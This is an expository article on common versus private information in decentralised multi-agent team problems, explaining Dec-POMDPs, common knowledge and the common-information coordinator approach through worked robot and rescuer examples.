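# Common and Private Information in Multi-Agent Decision Problems

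## What a team of agents knows and why it matters

In a team whose members see different things, *common information* is the data that every member holds at a given moment, and *private information* is what one member holds beyond that. The distinction belongs to decentralised decision-making, the theory of how several agents should act when they share a goal but not their observations. An agent, which control theorists call a "controller" or "station", is anything that receives data and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a transmitter on a network. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2014) recounts how the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began the study of such teams with static problems from organisations, and how the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen extended it in the early 1970s to systems that change over time. Separating common from private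 information matters mainly for computation, because it lets one treat a problem with many decision-makers, up to a point, as a problem with one.

### Two robots and two doors

Two robots are in a corridor with two doors, one on the left and one on the right. Behind one door is a crate they have come to fetch, and behind the other is a burst pipe that will flood the corridor if that door opens. The crate is equally likely to be behind either door. At each step, a robot can push the left door, push the right door, or wait, and a door opens only if both robots push it. Each robot has its own microphone, which gives a new reading of the crate's location at every step, either "left" or "right". Each reading is correct four times in five, and the two microphones err independently. Neither robot sees the other's readings or actions.

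The team earns 10 for opening the crate's door and loses 20 for opening the other door. Opening either door ends the task. The team loses 2 for a failed push (one robot pushing alone, or two robots pushing different doors) and 1 for each step in which both robots wait.

The crate's location is the *hidden state*, and a microphone reading is an *observation*. A robot's *history* is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Its *strategy* specifies an action for every history it might have. Both robots receive the same reward, so this is a *team problem*.

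The standard model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a set of hidden states with their starting probabilities, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, and a number of steps $T$. A probability $P(s', o \mid s, a)$ gives the chance that the agents' joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and produces the observations $o$, of which each agent sees only its own component. "Markov" means that the past affects the future only through the present state and the actions that follow. A reward $r(s,a)$ completes the model. The objective, as Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, write it, is the expected total

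$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

A set of strategies is *team-optimal* if no other set achieves a higher $J$. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal set of deterministic strategies, so the agents do not need to randomise. They can choose their strategies together beforehand, but each agent is on its own while acting.

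### One agent alone

Take one robot away and let the other be strong enough to open a door by itself. What remains is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the same model with a single agent. A strategy that listed an action for every possible history would soon become unmanageable, but the robot can replace its history with a *belief*, the probability it assigns to each hidden state. Bayes' rule keeps the belief current. From a belief $b_t$, an action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, the robot computes

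$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b_t(s)\,P(s', o_{t+1} \mid s, a_t)}{\sum_{s,\,s''} b_t(s)\,P(s'', o_{t+1} \mid s, a_t)}.$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in $s'$ and observing $o_{t+1}$, and the denominator rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the corridor, each reading of "left" multiplies the odds on the left by four. One reading takes the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second takes it to about 0.94. A "right" after a "left" brings it back to 0.5.

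Mahajan and Mannan give conditions under which an agent can safely replace the history with a summary. The agent must be able to compute the summary from what it knows, and the summary, together with the current action, must predict the reward and the summary's next value as well as the whole history would. A belief meets these conditions. Two histories that end in the same belief have the same prospects, whatever strategy led to them.

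*Dynamic programming* exploits this by solving the last step first. Let $V_t(b)$ be the best expected reward from step $t$ onwards for an agent with belief $b$. Then

$$V_T(b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(s,a) \mid b], \qquad V_t(b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(b') \mid b, a],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the next observation. Once the task ends, there is no further reward to add.

Suppose the lone robot has heard "left" once, so its belief is 0.8, and it has two steps remaining. Pushing on the left now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting loses 1 and brings a second reading, which agrees with the first with probability 0.68. If the readings agree, the belief rises to 0.94, and pushing on the left at the last step is worth about 8.24. If they disagree, the belief falls to 0.5 and either push is worth −5, so the robot would do better to wait again and lose another 1. Waiting now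 is therefore worth −1 + 0.68 × 8.24 − 0.32 × 1, or about 4.28, so the robot should listen again. Large POMDPs remain hard to solve exactly, but at every stage the agent needs only the best action for each belief, and there is a family of algorithms for finding it.

### Why a team cannot do the same

Suppose the second robot is back and robot 1 hears "left" on the first step. Robot 1 now believes with probability 0.8 that the crate is on the left, but whether it should push depends on robot 2's strategy, even though that strategy doesn't change robot 1's belief about the crate. If robot 2 pushes whichever door its own first reading indicates, then a push on the left opens the crate's door with probability 0.64, opens the wrong door with probability 0.04 and otherwise fails. Counting this step alone, the expected reward is 6.4 − 0.8 − 0.64 = 4.96, so robot 1 should push. If robot 2 collects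 two readings before it touches a door, a push is certain to fail, so robot 1 should wait.

A belief about the hidden state is therefore no longer enough, which *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) traces to the other agents' private information. Robot 1 has to estimate what robot 2 has heard. If robot 2 reasons the same way, how it acts on what it has heard depends on what it thinks robot 1 has heard, and so on. If the robots agree on strategies beforehand, they avoid this regress while acting, because each knows how the other responds to any history. The same difficulty arises in choosing the strategies, because each robot's best strategy depends on the other's.

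The robots' beliefs need not agree either. If robot 1 hears "left" and robot 2 hears "right", robot 1 puts the chance of the left door at 0.8 and robot 2 puts it at 0.2. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Someone with both readings would say 0.5. In *When to Communicate* (2026), communication has value because the robots' beliefs differ in this way.

Dynamic programming is intractable for a team even if each agent's belief covers both the hidden state and the other agents' private information. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) explains that this private information takes more and more possible forms over time, and that a backward calculation would have to solve each stage for every possible correlation among the agents' beliefs. Mahajan and Mannan attribute the difficulty to the loss of a property that dynamic programming relies on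 in the single-agent case, where the agent's expected future reward, given its belief and action, does not depend on the strategy it has been following. In a team, each agent's future depends on the others' past and future strategies, so it cannot choose its own actions one at a time without taking those strategies into account. In the worst case, a team problem is much harder to solve than a POMDP of similar size.

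### Splitting what the agents know

The *information structure* of a team problem specifies which agent knows which past observations and actions at each time. If every agent knows all of them, the team can be treated as a single agent, and the problem reduces to a POMDP. If each agent knows only its own history, no part of the single-agent method carries over directly. Most problems of interest lie between these extremes.

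Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, state the split in its usual form. The common information $c_t$ is the part of all past observations and actions that every agent knows at time $t$. The private information $p_t^i$ is the rest of what agent $i$ knows, including its latest observation. Two rules govern how they evolve:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cup z_{t+1}, \qquad z_{t+1} = \chi_{t+1}(p_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),$$

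$$p_{t+1}^i = \xi_{t+1}^i(p_t^i, a_t^i, o_{t+1}^i).$$

Here $z_{t+1}$ is the newly shared data, and $p_t$, $a_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ without a superscript stand for the private information, actions and new observations of all the agents together. The function $\chi$ is the *sharing rule*. Both $\chi$ and $\xi$ may differ from step to step, but they are fixed in the model before the start.

Common information never shrinks. Private information can shrink, because an agent shares some of it or has limited memory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) model this with a shared memory, to which each agent posts a prescribed part of its data after acting, and a local memory for each agent, which holds at most the agent's data that is not in the shared memory. Information is common only if every agent has it, so in a team of three, data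 that two agents have and the third lacks is still private.

Suppose the robots have a radio that works after every second step. Each robot then sends the other everything it has heard and done since the last exchange. They plan to wait during the first two steps. Robot 1 hears "left, left, right" and robot 2 hears "right, left, left". The last three columns of the table give the probability that the crate is on the left, as judged by someone who knows only $c_t$, by robot 1, and by robot 2.

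| Step | Common information $c_t$ | Robot 1's private information | Robot 2's private information | From $c_t$ alone | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | left | right | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | nothing | left, wait, left | right, wait, left | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 3 | all readings and actions from steps 1 and 2 | right | left | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The newly shared data $z_2$ is empty, and $z_3$ contains everything from the first two steps. The robots still disagree at step 3, but only because each has a step-3 reading that the other has not seen. Robot 1 had to allow for four possible pairs of readings at robot 2 in step 2, but only two possible readings in step 3. The same is true of robot 2 with respect to robot 1.

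A sharing rule may also depend on the data. If the rule were to radio only on hearing "right", silence would mean "left", so the reading would become common information either way.

Definitions of common information vary slightly. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) defines it as the union of everything shared so far. Mahajan and Mannan define it as whatever all agents know at time $t$ and will still know at every later time, which excludes anything that some agent will forget. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) studies two robots with limited communication. It defines the common history as the overlap of their two histories, and each robot reasons over what the other's unsent history might contain.

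### Knowing, and knowing that the others know

Suppose a technician tells robot 1 over a private line that the crate is on the left, then tells robot 2 the same thing over another line. Both robots now know where the crate is, but robot 1 does not know about the second call. If robot 1 expects robot 2 to push only after such a call, and thinks the chance that robot 2 got one is below 1 in 13, its best choice for this step is to wait. Robot 2 may reason the same way, so both may wait even though both know where the crate is.

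The crate's location is *mutual knowledge* in this case, meaning that everyone knows it. It would be *common knowledge* if everyone also knew that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which each student has privately learned that the instructor will be late. When one student says so aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

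Such an announcement can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, several diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and says he will ring a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. If two diners are messy, each can see the other, so both already know what the cook announced. Neither moves after the first ring. Each then realizes that she must be messy too, because otherwise the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. With $k$ messy diners it takes $k$ rings, and without the announcement the reasoning never starts.

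Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge exactly. He divides the possible states of the world into cells for each person. A person can tell which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is the true one. His example has four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Person 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and person 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. When the true state is α, person 1 gives the event {α, δ} probability 1/2, person 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But person 2 cannot rule out γ, and in γ person 1 could not rule out δ, where person 2's figure would be 1. Person 2 is therefore unsure whether person 1 knows that person 2's figure is 1/3, so that figure is not common knowledge.

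In general, an event is common knowledge if it contains every state reachable from the true state by moving through overlapping cells, alternating between one person's cells and the other's. Here those moves reach all four states. Aumann used this definition to prove that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their later probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those later probabilities must be equal. The robots can therefore hold different probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, only while these are not common knowledge. If the robots announce them, each can work out the other's reading, and both move to 0.5.

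Whatever is in $c_t$ is common knowledge in Aumann's sense, as long as the model and the sharing rule are common knowledge too, but common knowledge need not be in $c_t$. With two perfect microphones, the crate's location would be common knowledge even if the robots had shared nothing and $c_t$ was empty. If the microphones were right only 99 times in 100, listening alone would never make the location common knowledge, however many times both robots heard "left". Mahajan and Mannan argue that a single dynamic program for the whole team has to be based on common knowledge, because every agent must be able to do the calculation and get the same result. A belief computed from $c_t$ meets this requirement, and it makes beliefs about beliefs unnecessary, as *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* also notes.

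### Two older approaches

Control theorists already had two general ways of attacking team problems, which Nayyar and colleagues call the person-by-person approach and the designer's approach.

The person-by-person approach improves one agent's strategy at a time while holding the others fixed. The other agents become part of the environment, with their histories as part of the hidden state, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary POMDP if it remembers its own past. The procedure solves that POMDP, moves to the next agent, and continues until no agent can improve the team's reward alone. The result is *person-by-person optimal*, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, here with one reward shared by all agents. It may not be team-optimal. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, two agents each choose a or b. The team's reward is 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and -10 if they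 differ. If each agent initially chooses a with probability 0.9, the first agent's best reply is to always choose a, and the second agent then does the same. The team is stuck at 2, because either agent switching alone would reduce the reward to -10. If each agent initially chooses a with probability 0.1, the same procedure reaches 6.

Mahajan and Mannan warn that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. To address it, Sinha and colleagues overweight high rewards at first and gradually return to plain expected reward, which leads to 6 from both starting points. This method makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee the best one.

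The same approach is more dependable for simplifying an agent's strategy. If a simplification doesn't worsen the team's performance whatever strategies the other agents use, then it doesn't worsen performance at the team optimum either. Mahajan and Mannan use this argument to show that two transmitters sharing one channel, with independent data arrivals, can each ignore the past contents of their own buffers and use only the present contents.

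In the designer's approach, someone who knows the model but will see none of the data chooses, before the start, the rule each agent will use at each step to turn its data into an action. Dynamic programming applies to the designer's problem and yields a team-optimal answer, but each stage requires choosing among functions, whereas a POMDP requires choosing among actions. In the corridor without a radio, a robot may have received any one of 2 sequences of readings by step 1, 4 by step 2 and 8 by step 3, and its rule must pick one of three actions for each sequence. There are therefore 81 possible pairs of rules at step 1, 6,561 at step 2 and about 43 million at step 3.

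The radio makes the designer's task larger. A robot's rule for step 3 must now cover 32 cases, one for each combination of the four exchanged readings and its own new one, and each robot has nearly two quadrillion possible rules. But by step 3 both robots know the four exchanged readings. If an imagined coordinator also sees those readings and waits until then to choose, it has to cover only two cases per robot, one for each possible new reading.

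## One decision with one shared signal

Nayyar and colleagues introduce their method with a one-step problem, where the coordinator's advantage is easiest to see. Two agents see a shared signal $Y^*$, which is the common information, and each agent $i = 1, 2$ also sees a signal $Y^i$, which is its private information. The signals may depend on the hidden state $s$ and on one another, and both agents know all the probabilities. Agent $i$ takes the action $a^i = g^i(Y^*, Y^i)$, where $g^i$ is its strategy, and the team receives the reward $r(s, a^1, a^2)$. The problem is *static*, meaning that neither agent's action affects what the other observes.

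Suppose each signal is either 0 or 1 and each agent has two actions. An agent sees one of four combinations of shared and private signal, and its strategy picks an action for each combination. That gives $2^4 = 16$ strategies per agent and 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. A brute-force search computes the expected reward of each pair and keeps the best.

### Choosing prescriptions instead of actions

A hypothetical *coordinator* sees $Y^*$ but neither private signal. It gives each agent a *prescription*, a function $\gamma^i$ from the agent's private signal to an action, rather than choosing the actions itself, because the best action may depend on a private signal. The agent then takes the action $a^i = \gamma^i(Y^i)$. With a binary signal and two actions, there are four prescriptions: always 0, always 1, copy the signal, or do the opposite. The coordinator therefore compares 16 pairs of prescriptions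 for each of the two values of $Y^*$, which makes 32 evaluations instead of 256.

The coordinator has no fewer plans to choose from than the agents do. A full plan names one pair for each value of $Y^*$, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 plans. The coordinator saves work by choosing the pair for each value of $Y^*$ separately instead of trying all 256 combinations.

To see that the two problems are equivalent, write an agent's strategy as a table with a row for each value of $Y^*$ and a column for each value of its private signal. A prescription is one row of that table. If the agents already have strategies, the coordinator can reproduce them by reading off the row for the value $c$ that it sees:

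$$\gamma_c^i(y) = g^i(c, y) \quad \text{for every private signal } y.$$

Mahajan and Mannan call this step partial evaluation. For example, fixing $x = 2$ in $x^2 + xy + y^2$ leaves $y^2 + 2y + 4$, a function of $y$ alone. Conversely, if the coordinator has chosen a prescription for every value of $Y^*$, stacking these prescriptions as rows gives each agent a strategy, $g^i(c, y) = \gamma_c^i(y)$. In both directions, every combination of signals leads to the same actions as before, and therefore to the same reward, so the expected reward is also the same.

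Nobody has to play the coordinator, as Mahajan and Mannan point out, because each agent can do its calculation alone.

### Why the expected reward splits

Averaging first within each value of the shared signal, and then over those values, gives

$$J = \sum_{c} P(Y^* = c)\; \mathbb{E}\left[ r\big(s, \gamma_c^1(Y^1), \gamma_c^2(Y^2)\big) \,\middle|\, Y^* = c \right].$$

The agents cannot influence the weights $P(Y^* = c)$, because the signal arrives before they act. The prescriptions for $Y^* = 0$ appear only in the term for $Y^* = 0$, so changing them does not affect the other term. Maximising each term separately therefore maximises the sum.

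The same method fails with a private signal. The expected reward still splits into one term for each value of $Y^1$, but agent 2 cannot see $Y^1$, so its strategy appears in both terms. Changing that strategy might raise the term for $Y^1 = 0$ and lower the term for $Y^1 = 1$, so the terms have to be maximised together.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2014), in *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control*, give the count for any finite problem. Let $C$ be the set of values of the shared signal, $P^i$ the set of values of agent $i$'s private signal, and $A^i$ its set of actions. The number of evaluations falls from

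$$\left(\prod_i |A^i|^{|P^i|}\right)^{|C|} \quad \text{to} \quad |C| \prod_i |A^i|^{|P^i|}.$$

With the coordinator, the number of evaluations grows linearly, rather than exponentially, with the number of values the shared signal can take. If $Y^*$ had ten values and everything else stayed binary, brute force would need about 1.1 trillion evaluations and the coordinator would need 160. These counts assume that every evaluation takes the same time, so they are only a rough guide to running time. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) extends the reduction to a class of spaces that includes the real numbers, where there is no finite list to search, and shows that optimal strategies exist.

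### Two rescuers and an alarm

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a one-step problem small enough to solve by hand. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers receives a private signal of the victim's location, which is correct with probability 0.8, and must enter one door. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other. If they split up, the team loses 20 points in the first version of the problem and 2 in the second.

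Adding a shared signal lets us combine the two penalties into one problem. Suppose the building is on fire with probability 1/2, independently of where the victim is, and the penalty for splitting up is 20 in a fire and 2 otherwise. Both rescuers hear an alarm if and only if there is a fire.

| Hidden state | Both enter left | Both enter right | They split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim left, no fire | 10 | −10 | −2 |
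| Victim right, no fire | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Victim left, fire | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| Victim right, fire | −10 | 10 | −20 |

Each rescuer has four prescriptions: always enter left, always enter right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. If both follow their signals, they both find the victim with probability 0.64, both enter the wrong door with probability 0.04, and split up with probability 0.32. The expected reward is 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.64 = 5.36 without a fire and 6.4 − 0.4 − 6.4 = −0.4 with one. The next table gives all 32 expected rewards, with the value without the alarm before the slash and the value with the alarm after it.

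| Rescuer 1 \ Rescuer 2 | Left | Right | Follow | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 / 0 | −2 / −20 | 2 / −7 | −4 / −13 |
| Right | −2 / −20 | 0 / 0 | 2 / −7 | −4 / −13 |
| Follow | 2 / −7 | 2 / −7 | 5.36 / −0.4 | −1.36 / −13.6 |
| Opposite | −4 / −13 | −4 / −13 | −1.36 / −13.6 | −6.64 / −12.4 |

If the alarm is silent, both rescuers should follow their signals. If it sounds, both should ignore their signals and enter the same door, such as the left one. This strategy is team-optimal and earns 2.68 on average.

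Going right in a fire would do just as well as going left. If each rescuer does the coordinator's calculation alone, one may settle on left and the other on right, and they will split up and lose 20. To avoid this, they need to agree beforehand on how to break ties. Garrido-Merchán describes the same problem in agents that learn by practice. Two pairs can each learn a perfect convention, yet an agent from one pair may fail completely when matched with an agent from the other.

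Whether the rescuers should use their signals depends on the signals' accuracy as well as the penalty for splitting up. At a penalty of 20, following the signals becomes the better choice when their accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.81. Garrido-Merchán's conclusion that the penalty, and not the quality of the signals, determines the choice is therefore too strong.

The alarm is useful only because both rescuers hear it. If neither did, they would face an average penalty of 11 for splitting up, and their best plan would be to always follow their signals, which averages 2.48. If only rescuer 1 heard it, their best average would still be 2.48. Rescuer 2, not hearing the alarm, would keep following its signal during a fire, and rescuer 1 would then lose less by following its own signal (−0.4) than by always going left (−7). If rescuer 2 always went left instead, they would average at most 1.

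Someone who saw both private signals could make sure that both rescuers enter the same door, and would earn 6 whether or not there is a fire. In a fire, the rescuers could also earn 6 by entering the door indicated by a single camera that both can see and that is right with probability 0.8. Their two private signals, each as accurate as the camera, earn them nothing in a fire.

A shared signal helps only if it carries some information about the problem. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) proves that a signal independent of the hidden state and of the agents' observations, such as a coin toss that both can see, cannot improve a team's best result. The proof uses the same split. For each outcome of the toss, the agents play some pair of strategies. The average over outcomes cannot exceed the result of the best pair, so the agents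 do at least as well by playing that best pair every time. For example, rescuers who go left on heads and right on tails during a fire still average 0.

### The search that remains

Splitting on the shared signal does not reduce the number of prescriptions. An agent with a set of actions $A$ and a set of private values $P$ has $|A|^{|P|}$ prescriptions, because it can pair each private value with any action. Garrido-Merchán counts the combinations for three agents with four actions and eight private values each. Each agent has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ prescriptions, so the coordinator must compare about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations for one step. At a billion evaluations a second, that would take more than three days for each value of the shared signal. With the same three agents and four actions, the numbers grow as follows.

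| Private values per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 256 | about 17 million |
| 8 | 65,536 | about 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 16 | about 4.3 billion | about 7.9 × 10^28 |

Doubling the number of private values squares the number of prescriptions, whereas doubling the number of shared values only doubles the work. Garrido-Merchán infers that the method is practical mainly when the agents have little private information.

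An agent's private information sometimes includes parts it can ignore without loss. Nayyar and colleagues suggest looking for these parts first, since ignoring them leaves a prescription with fewer cases to cover. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* gives conditions under which the agents can compress their private information without reducing the team's reward.

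A signal shared by only some of the agents can also help. *The Prescription Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control with Word-of-Mouth Communication* (Dave and Malikopoulos, 2019) gives an example with three agents, three binary signals and two actions per agent. Agent 1 sees all three signals, agent 2 sees $Y^2$ and $Y^3$, and agent 3 sees only $Y^3$. A brute-force search compares $2^8 \times 2^4 \times 2^2 = 16{,}384$ sets of strategies. Only $Y^3$ is common to all three agents, and solving the problem separately for each of its values reduces the count to 256.

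Agents 1 and 2 also share $Y^2$, which can further reduce the number of evaluations. For each value of $Y^3$ and each action of agent 3, the other two agents can treat $Y^2 = 0$ and $Y^2 = 1$ as separate problems, each with two possible actions for agent 2 and four prescriptions for agent 1. Agent 3's action must be the same in both problems because agent 3 cannot see $Y^2$. After solving both problems for each of agent 3's two actions, we compare the totals. This takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64 evaluations.

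For each value of the shared signal, the coordinator faces a one-step team problem with private signals. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that this type of problem is NP-hard, even with two agents, two actions each and rewards of only 0 or 1. So no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of signal values, unless the travelling salesman problem and many others can also be solved in polynomial time.

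That is a worst-case result, and Tsitsiklis and Athans also describe an easier case. Two sensors each send one bit to a centre, which decides between two hypotheses. If the sensors' readings are independent once the true hypothesis is fixed, each sensor needs only a threshold rule, sending 1 if its reading favours one hypothesis strongly enough and 0 otherwise. A sensor with 20 possible readings then has 21 candidate rules instead of about a million. If the readings are still correlated once the hypothesis is fixed, thresholds may not be optimal, and the problem is NP-hard again.

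Tsitsiklis and Athans therefore suggest letting agents communicate even when it would not improve their decisions, because it can make good decisions much easier to compute. Suppose each of the three agents with eight possible private values announces whether its value is in the upper or lower half. The announcements have eight possible combinations, which become common information, and each agent is left with four possible private values. The coordinator then compares about 17 million combinations for each set of announcements, or about 134 million in all, instead of 2.8 × 10^14.

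## A shared memory that grows over time

In a one-step problem, the coordinator can treat each value of the shared signal separately. If there is a second step, its first prescriptions also affect what the agents see and do later. Nayyar and colleagues show this effect in a problem with two agents, two steps and binary variables. At each step, each agent receives one shared and one private signal, and it remembers every signal it has received. Each agent has $2^4$ possible rules for step 1 and $2^{16}$ for step 2, so there are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, pairs of strategies.

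The coordinator starts with step 2. By then it has seen one of four combinations of shared signals and has issued one of 16 pairs of prescriptions. For each of these 64 situations it compares 256 pairs of new prescriptions, which takes 16,384 evaluations. Step 1 adds 32 more. (The general formula that Nayyar and colleagues print leaves out the 16 earlier pairs and would give 1,056, but the figure of $2^{14}$ they quote for this example includes them.)

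The saving is large, but the number of situations still multiplies with each step. A lone agent avoids this growth by replacing its history with a belief. The coordinator can do the same if the agents share and remember data in a suitable way.

### Observations, memories and the order of events

Nayyar and colleagues call their model *partial history sharing*. It has $n$ agents and $T$ steps. The hidden state changes according to $s_{t+1} = f_t(s_t, a_t, w_t^0)$, where $w_t^0$ is random noise. At step $t$, agent $i$ has three kinds of data:

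- a current observation $o_t^i = h_t^i(s_t, w_t^i)$, which depends on the hidden state and the agent's own noise $w_t^i$;
- a local memory $m_t^i$, which holds some of its own past observations and actions;
- the shared memory $c_t$, which holds some of all the agents' past observations and actions.

The noise terms are independent of each other and of the starting state. The shared memory is the common information, and the agent's private information is $p_t^i = (m_t^i, o_t^i)$. Both memories start empty, and each step then runs as follows.

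1. Each agent makes its observation $o_t^i$.
2. Each agent takes the action $a_t^i = g_t^i(p_t^i, c_t)$, and the team receives $r(s_t, a_t)$.
3. Each agent posts some part of $\{m_t^i, o_t^i, a_t^i\}$ to the shared memory. The posts together make up the newly shared data $z_{t+1}$, and $c_{t+1} = c_t \cup z_{t+1}$.
4. Each agent keeps some or all of what it did not post as its new local memory $m_{t+1}^i$, and forgets the rest.
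5. The hidden state changes to $s_{t+1}$.

The agents choose only their actions. Rules in the model determine what they post and what they keep, and these rules may differ between agents and between steps. In the corridor example with the radio, the robots post nothing after odd steps and everything they have after even steps. Under other rules, the agents post everything after a fixed delay, post only their actions, or post nothing.

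Nayyar and colleagues also allow a *common observation*, which all the agents make at the same time and which immediately becomes common information. In the corridor, both robots can tell whether a door has opened. Then $z_{t+1}$ contains the posts from step $t$ and the common observation at step $t+1$.

### The coordinator's problem as a POMDP

Nayyar and colleagues prove their main result in five stages, beginning with the construction of the coordinator. At step $t$ it knows the common information and its own earlier prescriptions, and it chooses

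$$\gamma_t = (\gamma_t^1, \ldots, \gamma_t^n) = d_t(c_t, \gamma_1, \ldots, \gamma_{t-1}),$$

where $d_t$ is its rule for that step. Each agent then takes the action $a_t^i = \gamma_t^i(p_t^i)$. The hidden state, the observations and the rewards work exactly as before.

The second stage is to show that the coordinator faces a POMDP. Write $\gamma_t(p_t)$ for the joint action that results when every agent applies its prescription. The parts of the POMDP are then these:

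| In a POMDP | In the coordinator's problem |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | $x_t = (s_t, p_t^1, \ldots, p_t^n)$, the original hidden state and all private information |
| Action | $\gamma_t$, one prescription for each agent |
| Next observation | $z_{t+1}$, the newly shared data |
| Reward | $r(s_t, \gamma_t(p_t))$ |

A POMDP requires that the past affects the next hidden state and the next observation only through the present hidden state and action. To check this, recall the rule $\xi$ for updating private information and the sharing rule $\chi$. The probability of moving from $x = (s,p)$ to $x' = (s',p')$ while sharing $z$ is

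$$P(x', z \mid x, \gamma) = \sum_{o'} P(s', o' \mid s, \gamma(p))\; \mathbf{1}[p' = \xi(p, \gamma(p), o')]\; \mathbf{1}[z = \chi(p, \gamma(p), o')].$$

The sum runs over the agents' possible new observations $o'$. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so only observations that would produce both $p'$ and $z$ contribute. The right-hand side depends on what happened before step $t$ only through $x$, so the requirement holds. It would generally fail if the coordinator's hidden state were $s_t$ alone, because what an agent remembers can affect its later actions.

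### The belief and the dynamic programme

The third stage applies the standard result for POMDPs, which says that a single decision-maker loses nothing by replacing its history with its belief about the hidden state. For the coordinator, this is the *common-information belief*

$$\Pi_t(s, p) = P(s_t = s,\; p_t = p \mid c_t, \gamma_1, \ldots, \gamma_{t-1}).$$

After prescribing $\gamma_t$ and seeing $z_{t+1}$, the coordinator updates it by Bayes' rule:

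$$\Pi_{t+1}(x') = \frac{\sum_{x} \Pi_t(x)\, P(x', z_{t+1} \mid x, \gamma_t)}{\sum_{x,\,x''} \Pi_t(x)\, P(x'', z_{t+1} \mid x, \gamma_t)}.$$

This is the lone robot's formula with $x$ in place of the hidden state and $\gamma_t$ in place of the action. If the agents have no common observation, the update has two parts. Given $\gamma_t$, each possible $x$ determines what the agents would have posted, so the coordinator first rules out every $x$ that does not match the actual posts and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then moves these probabilities forward one time step, accounting for the random change in the hidden state and the agents' new observations.

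Let $\eta_t(\pi, \gamma, z)$ stand for the updated belief, and let $V_t(\pi)$ be the highest expected reward from step $t$ onwards when the coordinator's belief is $\pi$. Then

$$V_T(\pi) = \max_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_T, \gamma(p_T)) \mid \Pi_T = \pi\right],$$

$$V_t(\pi) = \max_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t, \gamma(p_t)) + V_{t+1}\big(\eta_t(\pi, \gamma, z_{t+1})\big) \mid \Pi_t = \pi\right] \quad \text{for } t < T.$$

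The expectation is over the values of $s_t$ and $p_t$ that $\pi$ allows, and over the data that the agents may share next. The maximising $\gamma$ is the best set of prescriptions for the belief $\pi$.

For any fixed plan of prescriptions, the expected reward is an average weighted by the entries of $\pi$, so it is linear in $\pi$. $V_t$ is the maximum of finitely many such functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex. Many POMDP algorithms rely on this shape, and Nayyar and colleagues point out that these algorithms can also be used here.

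### Why the agents can do as well as the coordinator

The result so far applies to an imagined decision-maker, the coordinator. In the fourth stage, Nayyar and colleagues prove that the agents can reproduce any strategy the coordinator uses, and that the coordinator can reproduce any strategies the agents use, with the same expected reward.

If the agents have strategies $g$, the coordinator can observe $c_t$ and then prescribe to each agent $i$ its strategy with $c_t$ fixed, $\gamma_t^i(\cdot) = g_t^i(\cdot, c_t)$. This is the same partial evaluation as in the one-step problem.

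The other direction needs one more argument, since the coordinator's rule uses its earlier prescriptions, which the agents have no record of. The agents can reconstruct these prescriptions because data stay in the shared memory, so an agent that knows $c_3$ also knows $c_1$ and $c_2$. It computes $\gamma_1 = d_1(c_1)$, then $\gamma_2 = d_2(c_2, \gamma_1)$, then $\gamma_3 = d_3(c_3, \gamma_1, \gamma_2)$, and applies its own part of $\gamma_3$ to its private information.

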